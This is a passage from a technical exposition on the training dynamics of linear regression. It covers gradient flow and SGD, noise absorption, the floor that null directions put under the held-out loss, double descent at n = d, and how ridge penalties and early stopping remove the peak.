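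At γ = 1 the average of 1/s is infinite, so the absorbed noise grows without limit, roughly as σ²(0.66√t − 0.5). By t = 1000 the training loss is 0.0025 and the held-out loss is 4.3, more than three times its value before training. The loss stays finite on any actual data set because the smallest eigenvalue is not exactly zero. For Gaussian inputs with d = n, the median of the smallest eigenvalue is about 0.3/d², well below the rough estimate of 2.5/d² from counting eigenvalues. With d = 300 that median is about 3 × 10⁻⁶, so the held-out loss would keep rising until t reached the hundreds of thousands unless training stopped earlier.

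Advani and Saxe tested both formulas on this same example. They used 300 Gaussian inputs with a signal-to-noise ratio of 5, trained from zero weights on 150, 300 and 600 samples, and repeated each run 20 times with new data. For each loss they plotted a band reaching two standard deviations either side of the average. The theory matched the simulations closely for both losses at all three sample sizes. The comparison is by eye, from plotted curves, but the theory has no free parameters to adjust. (Multiplying their time by n/d gives the t used here.) Bordelon and Pehlevan's simulations with 1000 inputs also follow the predicted held-out curves.

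### What gradient flow leaves out

Actual training takes steps of finite size, usually computes each step from a small batch of samples, and sometimes uses each sample only once. Linear regression is simple enough that theorists have worked out the effects of all three.

Finite steps matter least, provided each step uses the whole training set. A step of size η multiplies the noise-free error along an eigenvector by 1 − ηs, while gradient flow over the same time multiplies it by exp(−ηs). The two factors are nearly equal for small ηs. With η = 0.1 and γ = 1/2, they are 0.709 and 0.747 at the upper edge, and differ by less than 0.0001 at the lower edge. Small eigenvalues govern late training, so its behaviour hardly changes. But η must stay below 2/s₊, or the error along the steepest direction grows with every step. This limit is 0.69, 0.50 and 0.34 for γ = 1/2, 1 and 2.

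Mini-batches have a larger effect. Stochastic gradient descent, or SGD, estimates the slope at each step from B randomly chosen training samples. The estimate is right on average, but its random error kicks the weights about. Paquette, Adlam and colleagues (2022), in *Implicit Regularization or Implicit Conditioning?*, worked out the resulting losses exactly for large least-squares problems in which B is a vanishing fraction of n. Nishiyama and Imaizumi write the result for Marchenko–Pastur inputs as two equations:

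training(t) = training under gradient flow + τ ∫ K₂(t − u) training(u) du

held-out(t) = held-out under gradient flow + τ ∫ K₁(t − u) training(u) du

The integrals run from u = 0 to t. K₁ is the spectral average of s exp(−2st), and K₂ is the average of s² exp(−2st). The number τ = ηd/B measures the strength of the kicks. The variance of a kick at time u is proportional to the training loss at that moment, because large residuals make the estimated slope more erratic. Kicks are stronger along directions with large eigenvalues, which is why K₁ has a factor s, and their effect then decays at the usual rate. K₂ has a second factor s because the training loss weights the error along each direction by s.

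The quantities inside the integrals are positive or zero, so at any given t the average held-out loss is at least as high under SGD as under gradient flow. Paquette and colleagues conclude that the noise in SGD does not help generalisation in this setting, although many researchers have suggested that it helps networks generalise. They leave open whether it helps when the loss surface is not a simple bowl.

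SGD's sampling noise raises the final losses only if the student cannot fit every label. K₂ integrates to one half over all times, so a constant step size multiplies the final training loss by 1/(1 − τ/2). At γ = 1/2 and τ = 1, the training loss ends at 0.20 instead of the 0.10 reached by gradient flow, and the held-out loss ends at 0.50 instead of 0.40. At γ = 2 the student can fit every label, so the training loss under gradient flow goes to zero, the sampling noise dies out, and SGD ends with the same losses as gradient flow. For γ below 1, gradually reducing the step size to zero removes the extra loss.

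The factor 1/(1 − τ/2) becomes infinite at τ = 2, so SGD is stable only for steps smaller than 2B/d. With 1000 inputs and one sample per step, the limit is 0.002, hundreds of times smaller than for full-batch training. SGD follows gradient flow closely only if its steps are much smaller than this limit. Training to time t takes tγ/τ passes through the data, so at γ = 1/2 and τ = 0.1, SGD needs about 25 passes to reach the minimum near t = 5.

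Nishiyama and Imaizumi's theorem applies to a continuous random process that approximates SGD. Fan and Wang (2026), in *High-dimensional learning dynamics of multi-pass Stochastic Gradient Descent in multi-index models*, analyze both SGD itself, which uses discrete random batches, and the continuous approximation. In their limit, the batch size matters only through its ratio to the step size. They find that the two processes have the same limiting losses in least-squares regression, even for large steps, but differ for nonlinear models. Both reduce to gradient flow as the step size shrinks. The two equations above therefore describe SGD itself for linear students.

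Training with a single pass over the data changes the picture more fundamentally. If every step uses fresh samples, the average slope is that of the held-out loss, whose curvature is the same in all directions. The sample covariance matrix, and with it the Marchenko–Pastur law, drops out. In the two equations every eigenvalue becomes 1 and the two losses become equal, which leaves

d(excess loss)/dt = −(2 − τ) × excess loss + τσ²

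The excess loss approaches τσ²/(2 − τ) monotonically. In their 2017 preprint, Advani and Saxe also attributed a late rise in held-out loss to reusing examples. They regard gradient flow as a reasonable description of SGD when the learning rate is small and training revisits each example many times.

*Critical step size of stochastic gradient descent for a linear neuron* (Valeyre, 2026) solves the single-pass case exactly for any finite number of Gaussian inputs. In the units used here, the step size must be below 2/(d + 2) for one sample per step and below 2B/(d + B + 1) for batches of B. For large d, this condition agrees with the limit τ = 2. Engineers have long known an equivalent condition for adaptive filters. Valeyre also explains that SGD needs smaller steps than full-batch descent because full-batch stability depends only on the largest eigenvalue, whereas the noise in SGD depends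 on the sum of all the eigenvalues.

A single pass avoids the late rise but learns less from the data. In the running example at γ = 1/2, the best constant step size gives a held-out loss of 0.45 after one pass. Gradient flow on the same samples reaches a minimum of 0.35 and ends at 0.40. With 100 samples per dimension, the loss is 0.204 after one pass and 0.202 at the end of gradient flow. *High-dimensional limit of one-pass SGD on least squares* (2023) reports simulations with the same pattern, in which repeated passes help greatly on small data sets but make little difference on large ones.

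## Why does the held-out loss stop falling when samples are fewer than dimensions?

With half as many samples as dimensions (γ = 2), the held-out loss in the running example levels off at 0.90. Without label noise, an excess of 0.5 would still remain. To isolate this excess, we set σ² = 0 from here on.

### Directions with no gradient

Gradient flow never changes the student's component along a null direction, because every update is a combination of the training inputs and a null direction is perpendicular to all of them. This is also true with mini-batches, large steps and momentum. As *On the Bias-Variance Tradeoff* (2019) points out, gradient descent then ends at the solution closest to the starting weights. If the weights start at zero, this is the minimum-norm solution, the shortest weight vector that fits the data.

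In a model with two weights and one training input, (1, 1), a teacher with weights (1, 0) gives the label 1. A student that starts at (0, 0) can move only along (1, 1), and it stops at (½, ½), where it predicts the label correctly. Its weight error is then (½, −½). The squared length of this error is ½, half that of the teacher, and further training will not reduce it.

### The height of the floor

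Let r₀² be the squared length of the starting weights, drawn at random and independently of the teacher. The error along a null direction stays at the teacher's component minus the student's starting component. Its expected square is (r² + r₀²)/d, because the product of the two components averages to zero. There are d − n null directions, and the errors in all other directions decay to zero, so

final excess loss = (r² + r₀²)(d − n)/d = (r² + r₀²)(1 − 1/γ)

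The floor depends only on the number of zero eigenvalues, and the rest of the Marchenko–Pastur law determines how quickly the student reaches it. For Gaussian inputs, the formula is exact on average at any finite size, but the floor varies between training sets. With 1000 dimensions, 500 samples, r² = 1 and zero starting weights, its mean is 0.50 and its standard deviation is 0.02.

The next table is for r² = 1 and zero starting weights.

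| γ | Share of null directions | Smallest nonzero eigenvalue | Time when training loss reaches 0.01 | Excess loss at that time | Final excess loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1/3 | 0.05 | 3.0 | 0.39 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 0.17 | 2.0 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 9/10 | 4.7 | 0.26 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

The student with the least data reduces its training loss fastest but its excess loss least. At γ = 10 the nonzero eigenvalues average 10, so the training loss falls to near zero almost immediately, while the excess loss falls only from 1 to 0.9.

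Random starting weights raise the final held-out loss. If r₀² = r² = 1, the three final values double to 0.67, 1 and 1.8. When r₀² exceeds r²/(γ − 1), the trained student does worse on new data than one that always predicts zero. For γ = 10 and r² = 1, this threshold is about 0.11. Advani and Saxe therefore recommend small starting weights when data are scarce. Umar and Laio (2026), in *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks*, give the same advice for two-layer linear networks.

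If the student's weights start at zero, a better training algorithm would not lower the floor, because the training data lack the necessary information. Exact labels determine only the teacher's components within the span of the training inputs. If the teacher points in a random direction, each remaining component is as likely to be positive as negative, so the best guess is zero, which is the value the student already has.

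### Why the training loss still reaches zero

The training loss weights each squared error by its eigenvalue, so errors in null directions count for nothing. Multiplying the Marchenko–Pastur density by s removes the point mass at zero and cancels the 1/s in the formula, which leaves half an ellipse between s₋ and s₊. The training loss is an average of exp(−2st) over this simple shape, and Levi, Beck and Bar Sinai (2023), in *Grokking in Linear Estimators*, give it in closed form. In the units used here,

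training loss = (r² + r₀²) exp(−2(1 + γ)t) I₁(4√γ t)/(2√γ t)

where I₁ is a modified Bessel function. For large t this falls like exp(−2s₋t)/t^1.5, so it goes to zero at every γ.

Levi and colleagues trained students with 1000 inputs at γ = 1.5 and found that both losses followed the theory with no fitted parameters. The training loss fell to zero, and the held-out loss flattened at a third of its initial value. Their students started from random weights of the same typical length as the teacher, so half of the remaining held-out loss came from the starting weights.

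Since the noise-free excess loss falls at a rate of twice the training loss, it must stand still once the training loss is zero.

### More samples lower the floor in a straight line

A new training input almost always has a component outside the span of the earlier ones. That component gives one null direction a positive eigenvalue, and the student then learns the teacher's weight along it exactly. Each sample lowers the floor on the held-out loss by the same amount on average, (r² + r₀²)/d, until the floor reaches zero at n = d. With 1000 dimensions, r² = 1 and zero starting weights, the floor is 0.9 with 100 samples, 0.8 with 200 and 0.5 with 500.

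Bordelon and Pehlevan split the loss into bias, which would remain after averaging the weights of infinitely many students trained on separate data sets, and variance, which this averaging would remove. A student that starts from zero weights recovers the part of the teacher that lies in a random n-dimensional subspace. Averaged over data sets, this part equals the teacher multiplied by n/d = 1/γ. The bias is therefore r²(1 − 1/γ)², and the variance is r²(1/γ)(1 − 1/γ).

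At γ = 2 and r² = 1, the bias and variance terms are both 0.25. Averaging E students divides only the variance by E, so two students with 500 samples each have a loss of 0.375, and adding more students cannot bring the loss below 0.25. A single student trained on all 1000 samples reaches zero loss if the labels are exact.

### What weight decay removes

Weight decay adds a pull of −λw to gradient flow. In a null direction the data exert no pull at all, so the student's component u obeys

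du/dt = −λu, which gives u(t) = u(0) exp(−λt)

The component shrinks towards zero, whatever the teacher's component is. Squaring the error and adding up the null directions gives their contribution to the excess loss:

(1 − 1/γ)(r² + r₀² exp(−2λt))

Weight decay thus removes the leftover starting weights' contribution to the excess loss but not the teacher's. With γ = 2, r² = r₀² = 1 and λ = 0.001, the excess loss is 0.98 at t = 20, when the training loss is already close to zero. It then falls slowly to 0.51 by t = 2000 and eventually to 0.50. In the directions with positive eigenvalues, weight decay also keeps the student's weights slightly short of the teacher's, which adds about r²λ²/(γ − 1)³ to the excess loss, or one millionth in this example. The excess loss never falls below r²(1 − 1/γ), whatever the value of λ or the length of training.

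Levi and colleagues also solve the case with weight decay, and their full formula contains the teacher's part. They then state that the losses behave the same late in training for γ above 1 as for γ below 1, where both end at small values proportional to λ². This is wrong for the held-out loss because it omits the null directions. At γ = 1.5 their late-time expressions become negative, which is impossible for a squared error.

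Kim (2026), in *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock*, calculates how momentum changes the speed at which weight decay shrinks the null components. If the decay term is part of the gradient, momentum accumulates it, and the null components shrink by a fraction of about ηλ/(1 − β) per step, where η is the step size and β the momentum coefficient. If the optimiser applies the decay directly to the weights, the fraction is only ηλ. At the common setting β = 0.9, decay through the gradient is ten times faster. Kim measures the loss relative to the point where training with weight decay ends, so this measure excludes the part of the teacher that the data do not reveal.

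*To Grok Grokking* (Xu, Vardi and Safran, 2026) proves that a linear student with more features than samples, trained with weight decay, eventually reaches a held-out loss below any chosen ε. This does not contradict the floor, because the theorem requires at least on the order of b⁴|w\*|⁴/ε² samples, where b is an upper bound on the length of the inputs. Inputs with d coordinates of variance one have a length of about √d. For large d, the condition can then hold with fewer samples than dimensions only if ε is far larger than r², and a student that always predicts zero already meets such a target.

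Xu and colleagues' experiments on linear students show the same thing. By default they used 100 samples, 1000 features of variance 1/1000, a teacher of length one and a target loss of 0.01. Always predicting zero gives a loss of 0.001, which is already below the target. The initial loss of about 1 came almost entirely from the random starting weights, so the student could reach the target just by shrinking those weights towards zero. They also analyse a teacher whose weights are all zero, which isolates this effect because there is nothing to learn.

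### Plateaus that end

A held-out curve can be flat even when the student has not reached the floor. The training loss helps distinguish the possible causes.

| Cause of the plateau | Training loss meanwhile | What ends it |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher's components in null directions | near zero | more samples |
| Starting weights in null directions | near zero | weight decay, after a time of order 1/λ |
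| Small nonzero eigenvalues | small, still falling | longer training |
| Deep linear network started near zero | close to its starting value | longer training |

Small nonzero eigenvalues matter most near γ = 1. At γ = 1 with r² = 1, the noise-free excess loss is 0.04 at t = 100 and still 0.013 at t = 1000. This slow decline looks like a plateau on an ordinary time axis. A logarithmic axis distinguishes it from a true floor, because the excess loss halves with every fourfold increase in time, while a floor stays level. Bordelon and Pehlevan show that the held-out loss can also fall in steps if the variances of the inputs form widely separated groups, because the student learns one group of directions after another, with a wait before each.

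A deep linear network stalls for a different reason. It multiplies the input by several weight matrices in turn, so its prediction is still linear in the input, but the gradient for each layer contains the product of all the other layers. If every layer starts near zero, every gradient is tiny. In the simplest case there is one direction, with eigenvalue 1 and a teacher component of 1, and two layers with equal weights. The product p of the two weights obeys

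dp/dt = 2p(1 − p)

The two-layer network reaches one half at t = 4.6 when p starts at 0.0001, and at t = 6.9 when p starts a hundred times smaller. With three equal layers, the same starting values give times of about 21 and 99. *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks* (2026) cites the general result that, as the starting weights shrink, the waiting time grows logarithmically with two layers and as a power law with more.

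During this stall the network has learned almost nothing, so the training and held-out losses are both high. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) therefore distinguishes plateaus in the training error from delayed generalisation, in which the held-out loss improves long after the student has fitted the training data.

Adding layers does not help the model learn along the null directions. Updates to the first layer are still sums of multiples of the training inputs, so its weights along those directions stay at their initial values. The later layers do grow, and they amplify those initial values, which is another reason to start from small weights.

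### If the teacher lies in the span of the data

The formula for the floor assumes that the teacher's squared length is spread evenly over the eigenvectors of S, so that a share 1 − 1/γ of it lies in the null directions. For Gaussian inputs, this is true on average for any teacher chosen before the inputs. For a particular teacher and training set, the floor when training starts from zero weights is the squared length of the part of the teacher outside the span of the training inputs.

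When the only training input is (1, 1), a teacher with weights (1, 1) lies in the span of that input, and a student starting from zero recovers it exactly. A teacher with weights (1, −1) is perpendicular to the input, so it gives the input a label of zero. The student's weights then stay at zero, and the excess loss stays at its initial value of 2.

If the whole teacher lies in the span, only the starting weights contribute to the floor. Weight decay can then bring the excess loss close to zero. Kim shows that when λ is small, the final student differs from the teacher only by an amount proportional to λ.

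Independent Gaussian inputs almost never produce this situation, but structured inputs can. Suppose the inputs have 1000 coordinates but vary only within a 50-dimensional subspace that contains the teacher. Fifty samples are then generally enough to span the subspace. Training doesn't change the student's weights along the other 950 directions, which are null, but new inputs have no component along them either. Kim calls these directions population-null and distinguishes them from null directions that affect predictions on new inputs. When every input coordinate varies independently, as in the model here, all null directions affect those predictions.

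## Why is the held-out loss worst when samples equal dimensions, and what removes the peak?

Label noise adds a peak to the fully trained loss. To derive it, let t go to infinity in the formula for the excess loss during training. Along every direction with a nonzero eigenvalue, the unlearned signal disappears and the absorbed noise reaches its final value, σ²/(ns). The total is σ²/n times the sum of 1/s over the nonzero eigenvalues. Adding the teacher's components in the null directions gives

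final excess loss = σ²γ/(1 − γ) for γ below 1

final excess loss = r²(1 − 1/γ) + σ²/(γ − 1) for γ above 1

Hastie and colleagues prove both limits for inputs whose coordinates are independent, follow the same distribution and have a finite moment of order slightly above four. The next table gives the formulas' values for 1000 dimensions, r² = 1 and σ² = 0.2.

| Samples n | γ | Signal in null directions | Absorbed noise | Final excess loss |
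|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.92 |
| 500 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| 800 | 1.25 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| 900 | 1.11 | 0.10 | 1.80 | 1.90 |
| 1100 | 0.91 | 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 1200 | 0.83 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2000 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

Increasing the number of samples from 500 to 900 nearly triples the excess loss. Between 800 and 1200 samples, the trained student does worse than one that always predicts zero, which has an excess loss of 1. Researchers call this fall, rise and second fall in loss double descent. Hastie and colleagues credit the name to Belkin and colleagues, who described the pattern in neural networks and random forests.

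In the proportional limit, the loss diverges only at γ = 1. For Gaussian inputs at finite size, the exact formula for the average of 1/s has n − d − 1 or d − n − 1 in the denominator, so with 1000 dimensions the expected loss is infinite at 999, 1000 and 1001 samples. Without label noise, the loss has no peak and falls in a straight line to zero at n = d.

### Why small eigenvalues amplify noise

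Suppose a student has one weight and one training sample, with input 0.1. The teacher's weight is 1 and the label noise is 0.3, so the label is 0.4. The student fits this label exactly with a weight of 4. On a new input of size 1, its prediction is off by 3, ten times the noise in the label.

Fitting the noise also leaves a squared weight error of σ²/(ns) along each eigenvector, where s is its eigenvalue, so the error is large when s is small. At γ = 0.9, about one sixth of the eigenvalues lie below 0.1, and they account for 84 per cent of the average of 1/s.

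At γ = 1, the spectrum extends down to zero. With 1000 samples and 1000 dimensions, the smallest eigenvalue alone adds about 670 to the excess loss when it takes its median value. Exactly one weight vector fits all 1000 noisy labels, and the student must use it however large its norm is.

With more dimensions than samples, many weight vectors fit the labels, and gradient flow from zero converges to the shortest one. Hastie and colleagues compute its limiting squared length, which for γ above 1 is r²/γ + σ²/(γ − 1). In the running example this is 2.7 with 900 samples, 0.70 with 500 and 0.12 with 100, while the teacher's squared length is 1. Extra input coordinates let the student spread the same fit over more weights, each smaller. The smallest nonzero eigenvalue, (√γ − 1)², moves away from zero as γ grows, so the weights absorb less noise.

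### Training at γ = 1

At γ = 1 the density near zero is about 1/(π√s), and this determines how both losses behave late in training. The factor exp(−2st) is negligible unless s is of order 1/t or smaller, so for large t we can replace the density by its form near zero. Without label noise,

excess loss ≈ r² ∫ exp(−2st)/(π√s) ds = r²/√(2πt)

The training loss has an extra factor s inside the integral, which gives

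training loss ≈ r²/(4√(2π) t^1.5)

With label noise, the absorbed noise is σ² times the integral of (1 − exp(−st))²/(π s^1.5). Substituting u = st takes a factor √t outside the integral, and the rest is a pure number:

absorbed noise ≈ 2(2 − √2)/√π × σ²√t ≈ 0.66σ²√t

By time t the student has fitted most of the noise along directions with s above 1/t and little of it below. Near that boundary, each direction has an error of order σ²t/n. The share of eigenvalues there is proportional to 1/√t, so the total error from these directions grows as √t. The training loss falls as σ²/√(2πt), more slowly than without noise, because the labels now also contain noise along the small-eigenvalue directions.

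The peak therefore takes time to form. At t = 16 in the running example, the held-out loss at γ = 1 is still below the 0.90 at γ = 2. It passes 0.90 at about t = 30 and keeps rising. Advani and Saxe plot the predicted loss against n/d for training times up to 1000 and show a clear spike at n = d.

### Learning time also peaks at n = d

Small eigenvalues slow training down even when the labels are exact. Le Cun and colleagues measured this cost as the number of times the student must process a training example. With the step size set to one over the largest eigenvalue, the error along the slowest direction shrinks by a factor e in about s₊/s₋ passes through the data, and each pass processes n examples. Writing α for n/d, the cost is proportional to

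d × α (√α + 1)²/(√α − 1)²

The number of passes the student needs diverges at α = 1. As α grows beyond 1, the spectrum narrows and the student needs fewer passes, but each pass takes longer. The total number of examples processed, counting repeats, reaches a minimum of 34d at α = (1 + √2)² ≈ 5.83 and eventually grows in proportion to n. This minimum is half of the 68d at α = 2, so a student can finish training sooner with more data.

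The calculation requires the Marchenko–Pastur edges to be accurate at moderate size. The histograms from 200-dimensional ±1 inputs, averaged over 100 training sets at n/d = 0.6 and n/d = 4, support this. Le Cun and colleagues tested the learning time separately, using 100 inputs drawn uniformly between −1 and 1 and noise-free labels. They trained each student until its error was within 0.001 of the minimum and averaged 20 runs at each sample size. The number of iterations peaked clearly at n = d and was lowest between n/d = 4 and 5, somewhat below the predicted n/d = 5.83.

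The discrepancy makes little difference to the time. The formula gives 36d at α = 4, only 6 per cent above its minimum, so an average of 20 runs could easily put the minimum in the wrong place. The formula also counts only the slowest direction, which dominates when the error target is very strict. The simulation is therefore good evidence for the peak, but only weak evidence for exactly where the minimum lies.

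### More parameters help only if they add signal

Beyond the peak, the final excess loss falls until the growing floor outweighs the shrinking noise. Setting the derivative with respect to γ to zero gives r²/γ² = σ²/(γ − 1)², so the local minimum is at

γ = r/(r − σ), where the excess loss is 2rσ − σ²

With r² = 1 and σ² = 0.2, the local minimum beyond the peak is at γ = 1.81, where the excess loss is 0.69. Every student with γ below 0.78 does better, and the excess loss goes to zero as γ does. If σ² is at least r², there is no local minimum. The excess loss beyond the peak then falls towards r² from above as γ grows, so no student there does better than one that always predicts zero.

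The curve also does not compare small and large models on one task, because raising d at fixed n gives the teacher more coordinates along with the student and spreads the same r² over more weights. To test whether a larger model helps, we need a fixed teacher that uses many features and a student that receives only the first d of them.

Hastie and colleagues solve this version for independent features. Let κ be the fraction of r² that lies in the features the student receives. The remaining signal, (1 − κ)r², looks to the student exactly like extra label noise, because the hidden features are independent of the visible ones. The formulas above therefore apply with κr² in place of r² and σ² + (1 − κ)r² in place of σ². The hidden signal is also missing from every prediction, which adds (1 − κ)r²:

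γ below 1: (1 − κ)r² + [σ² + (1 − κ)r²] γ/(1 − γ)

γ above 1: (1 − κ)r² + κr²(1 − 1/γ) + [σ² + (1 − κ)r²]/(γ − 1)

The peak now appears even when the labels contain no noise, since hidden signal takes its place.

Whether a large model has lower held-out loss than a small one depends on how fast κ grows as γ increases. Hastie and colleagues let the hidden fraction fall as 1 − κ = (1 + γ)^(−a). We can compare a slow decay with a fast one for r² = 1 and σ² = 0.2.

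| Decay rate a | Lowest excess loss below γ = 1 | Lowest excess loss above γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.99, at γ = 0.1 | 0.87, at γ = 3.5 |
| 5 | 0.44, at γ = 0.4 | 0.70, near γ = 1.8 |

With a = 1.5, each new feature still adds signal after the student can fit every label, and the best model has 3.5 times as many weights as samples. With a = 5, the first features hold nearly all the signal and the best model is small. In both cases the loss rises again for very large γ, because the floor approaches r².

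Werner (2026), in *Double descent for least-squares interpolation on contaminated data*, simulated a teacher that used only 20 features. The student had 50 training samples and was offered from 5 to 5000 features. With a signal-to-noise ratio of 2 or 5, the held-out loss was lowest at exactly 20 features and peaked at 50, then fell again but never returned to its earlier minimum. With a ratio below 1, the loss rose all the way to the peak, and the largest models did better than any model with fewer features than samples. We expect this from the formulas, since a student with so little signal does best when its weights are close to zero.

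### The best ridge penalty

With a ridge penalty, the signal and noise errors along a direction with eigenvalue s add up to an expected squared error of

(r²/d) λ²/(s + λ)² + (σ²/n) s/(s + λ)²

The penalty λ limits the noise term in each direction, because s/(s + λ)² is never larger than 1/(4λ). Over all directions, the noise adds at most γσ²/(4λ) to the loss, so any positive λ keeps the loss finite at γ = 1.

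A single λ might seem a poor compromise, since small eigenvalues need more protection than large ones. In fact one value is best for all of them. Differentiating the squared error with respect to λ gives

2s(r²λ/d − σ²/n)/(s + λ)³

The sign depends only on the bracket, which does not contain s. Every direction with a nonzero eigenvalue therefore improves as λ increases to

λ = γσ²/r²

and gets worse beyond it. In null directions the penalty makes no difference when training starts from zero. At this λ the squared error along each direction simplifies to (σ²/n)/(s + λ), and the sum over all d directions is

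excess loss = γσ² m(−λ)

where m is the Stieltjes transform from earlier. In the running example the best penalties are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 for γ = 1/2, 1 and 2, and the excess losses are 0.15, 0.36 and 0.62.

*A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares* (Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani, 2018) gives a second argument for the same λ. If the teacher's weights and the label noise are Gaussian, ridge regression with this penalty computes the average of all possible teachers, weighted by how probable each is given the data. No method has a lower expected squared error than this average. Ridge's expected loss depends only on the variances of the weights and the noise, so the same penalty is best for ridge even when they aren't Gaussian.

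Too small a penalty does more harm than too large a one. At γ = 1, the excess loss is 0.36 at the best λ. It rises to 0.48 for λ = 1, 0.95 for λ = 0.01 and 3.1 for λ = 0.001. Setting λ by the formula requires knowing r² and σ², but Hastie and colleagues prove that leave-one-out cross-validation, which tests a student on each sample after fitting it to all the others, leads to the same limiting loss.

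Tuning removes the peak, but the effect of noise on the loss still changes at γ = 1. Advani and Saxe work out the case of very small noise, where the tuned excess loss is about σ² at γ = 1/2, rσ at γ = 1, and r²/2 at γ = 2. Halving the standard deviation of the noise, σ, therefore cuts the loss to a quarter at γ = 1/2 and to a half at γ = 1, but barely changes it at γ = 2.

With hidden features, tuning the penalty also changes which model size is best. For a = 1.5 in the running example, the lowest excess loss with a tuned penalty is 0.73, at γ = 1.1. Without a penalty, the lowest is 0.87, at γ = 3.5, and γ = 1.1 is one of the worst choices. Hastie and colleagues observe the same reversal for a = 2, where the tuned model does best close to the ratio at which the unpenalised model's loss peaks.

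### Stopping training early

Stopping early also prevents the student from fitting the noise along directions with small eigenvalues. Along a direction with eigenvalue s, gradient flow for time t leaves a signal error that is a fraction exp(−st) of the teacher's component, while ridge leaves a fraction λ/(s + λ). With the best λ, the two fractions are equal at the turning time from the section on training, (1/s) ln(1 + r²s/(γσ²)). Gradient flow would match tuned ridge exactly if we could stop each direction at its own turning time.

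A real run has to stop all directions at once, and in the running example at γ = 1 the best stopping time is about t = 3. This is close to ideal for a direction with s = 0.2, whose squared error is only 1 per cent higher than with tuned ridge. The best stopping time for a direction with s = 1 is t = 1.8, so by t = 3 it has fitted too much noise and its squared error is 10 per cent higher than with tuned ridge.

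| γ | Excess loss at the end of training | At the best stopping time | With the best ridge penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| 1 | diverges | 0.37 | 0.36 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.62 |

Advani and Saxe find that, at a signal-to-noise ratio of 5, stopping training at the best time gives a held-out loss within 3 per cent of the tuned ridge loss for every n/d they plot. The difference is largest near n = d, where the eigenvalues are most spread out. Both losses include the label noise σ², which makes the percentage difference look smaller. At γ = 1 in the running example, early stopping gives a held-out loss 1.7 per cent higher than tuned ridge and an excess loss 2.6 per cent higher.

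Ali and colleagues prove that, for any inputs, the excess loss at the best stopping time is between 1 and 1.22 times that of tuned ridge, averaged over teacher directions. They also show that when the inputs are independent with equal variance, the excess loss of gradient flow at every time t is at most 1.69 times that of ridge with penalty λ = 1/t. This pairing is only a rough guide to when to stop. In the running example, the best penalties correspond to times of 10, 5 and 2.5, but the best stopping times are about 5, 3 and 1.4.

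Combining early stopping with a penalty helps only if the penalty is too weak. *On Regularization via Early Stopping for Least Squares Regression* (2024) shows that the best stopping time goes to infinity as the penalty approaches its optimal value, and that early stopping never helps with a larger penalty. Early stopping also depends on small starting weights, because it leaves the student's weights closer to their starting values.

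### When more data never hurts

*Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent* (Nakkiran, Venkat and colleagues, 2020) proves that with the best ridge penalty, adding a sample never increases the expected held-out loss. The theorem covers Gaussian inputs with independent, equal-variance coordinates. It holds for every fixed teacher and all finite d and n, not only in the proportional limit.

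The proof uses the simplified form of the tuned loss. Multiplying s by n gives an eigenvalue of XᵀX, and in those terms

excess loss = expected value of Σ σ²/(ns + dσ²/r²)

The second term in the denominator does not depend on n. A new sample x adds the matrix xxᵀ to XᵀX, and because xxᵀ has no negative eigenvalues, adding it cannot lower any eigenvalue of XᵀX. No denominator shrinks, so no term in the loss rises. Without a penalty this argument fails when n is below d, because a new sample turns a zero eigenvalue, which adds no noise to the fitted weights, into a small positive one, which adds a lot.

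Nakkiran and colleagues extend the result to penalties larger than the optimal one, provided the penalty nλ on the summed squared error stays fixed as n grows. They also construct a counterexample with non-Gaussian inputs and input-dependent noise variance, in which even a tuned ridge student gets worse with more data. They conjecture that the tuned loss still never rises with more data when the inputs are correlated Gaussians, and numerical checks support this.

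The same paper proves a similar result for model size. The student receives d random projections of a longer input, and with the best penalty its expected loss never rises as d grows. By contrast, Hastie and colleagues' tuned student did best near γ = 1 and worse with more features. The results differ because each random projection adds the same share of the teacher's signal on average, whereas later features in Hastie and colleagues' model add less and less.

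### Missing and additional peaks

Klishin, Kutz and Manohar (2026), in *Origins and mitigation of double descent in reduced order modeling*, tested the conditions for a peak on measured data. They reconstructed global maps of sea-surface temperature from up to 200 point sensors, describing each map as a combination of 100 fixed patterns. The sensors correspond to samples and the patterns to dimensions. They tried all 16 combinations of four choices:

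- sensors placed by an algorithm or at random
- measurement noise or none
- the full maps, or maps restricted to the 100 patterns
- ordinary least squares or a ridge-type penalty

The penalty removed the peak completely in every combination. Without it, the error spiked when the data contained a disturbance the model could not represent (measurement noise or temperature variation outside the 100 patterns) and the sensors also produced small eigenvalues, usually because their number was close to 100. The peak in the linear theory likewise comes from noise or hidden signal divided by a small s. Half of the tests used sensor positions that were not random, so the mechanism does not depend on the Marchenko–Pastur law, although the law predicts the size of the peak for independent inputs. Klishin and colleagues recommend using fewer sensors than patterns, together with a penalty.

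In Werner's simulations with clean data, sparse least trimmed squares, a robust method that fits only the half of the samples with the smallest residuals, also had no visible peak. For the ordinary minimum-norm fit, corrupting some training labels raised the loss at small model sizes but did not remove the peak at n = d.

*Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) concludes that there is still no complete theory of the peak for neural networks, although solvable models such as linear regression explain it rigorously. Cheng and Spiegel (2026), in *Understanding Double Descent through Universal Compression*, tested whether averaging over many plausible weight settings removes the peak, as the link between ridge and the average over teachers would suggest. They added noise to the gradient steps so that training wandered among weight settings that fit the data, and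 then averaged the predictions. This approximate average had no pronounced peak, while ordinary SGD did. When the labels were random, leaving nothing to learn, the average's loss stayed near log 10, the loss of a uniform guess among ten classes, and the SGD-trained network's loss at the peak was roughly four times as high. This is consistent with the linear account, in which the peak comes from using a single fit to the noise. However, the averaging method also includes a Gaussian prior that favours small weights, so the comparison does not separate the effect of averaging from that of the prior.

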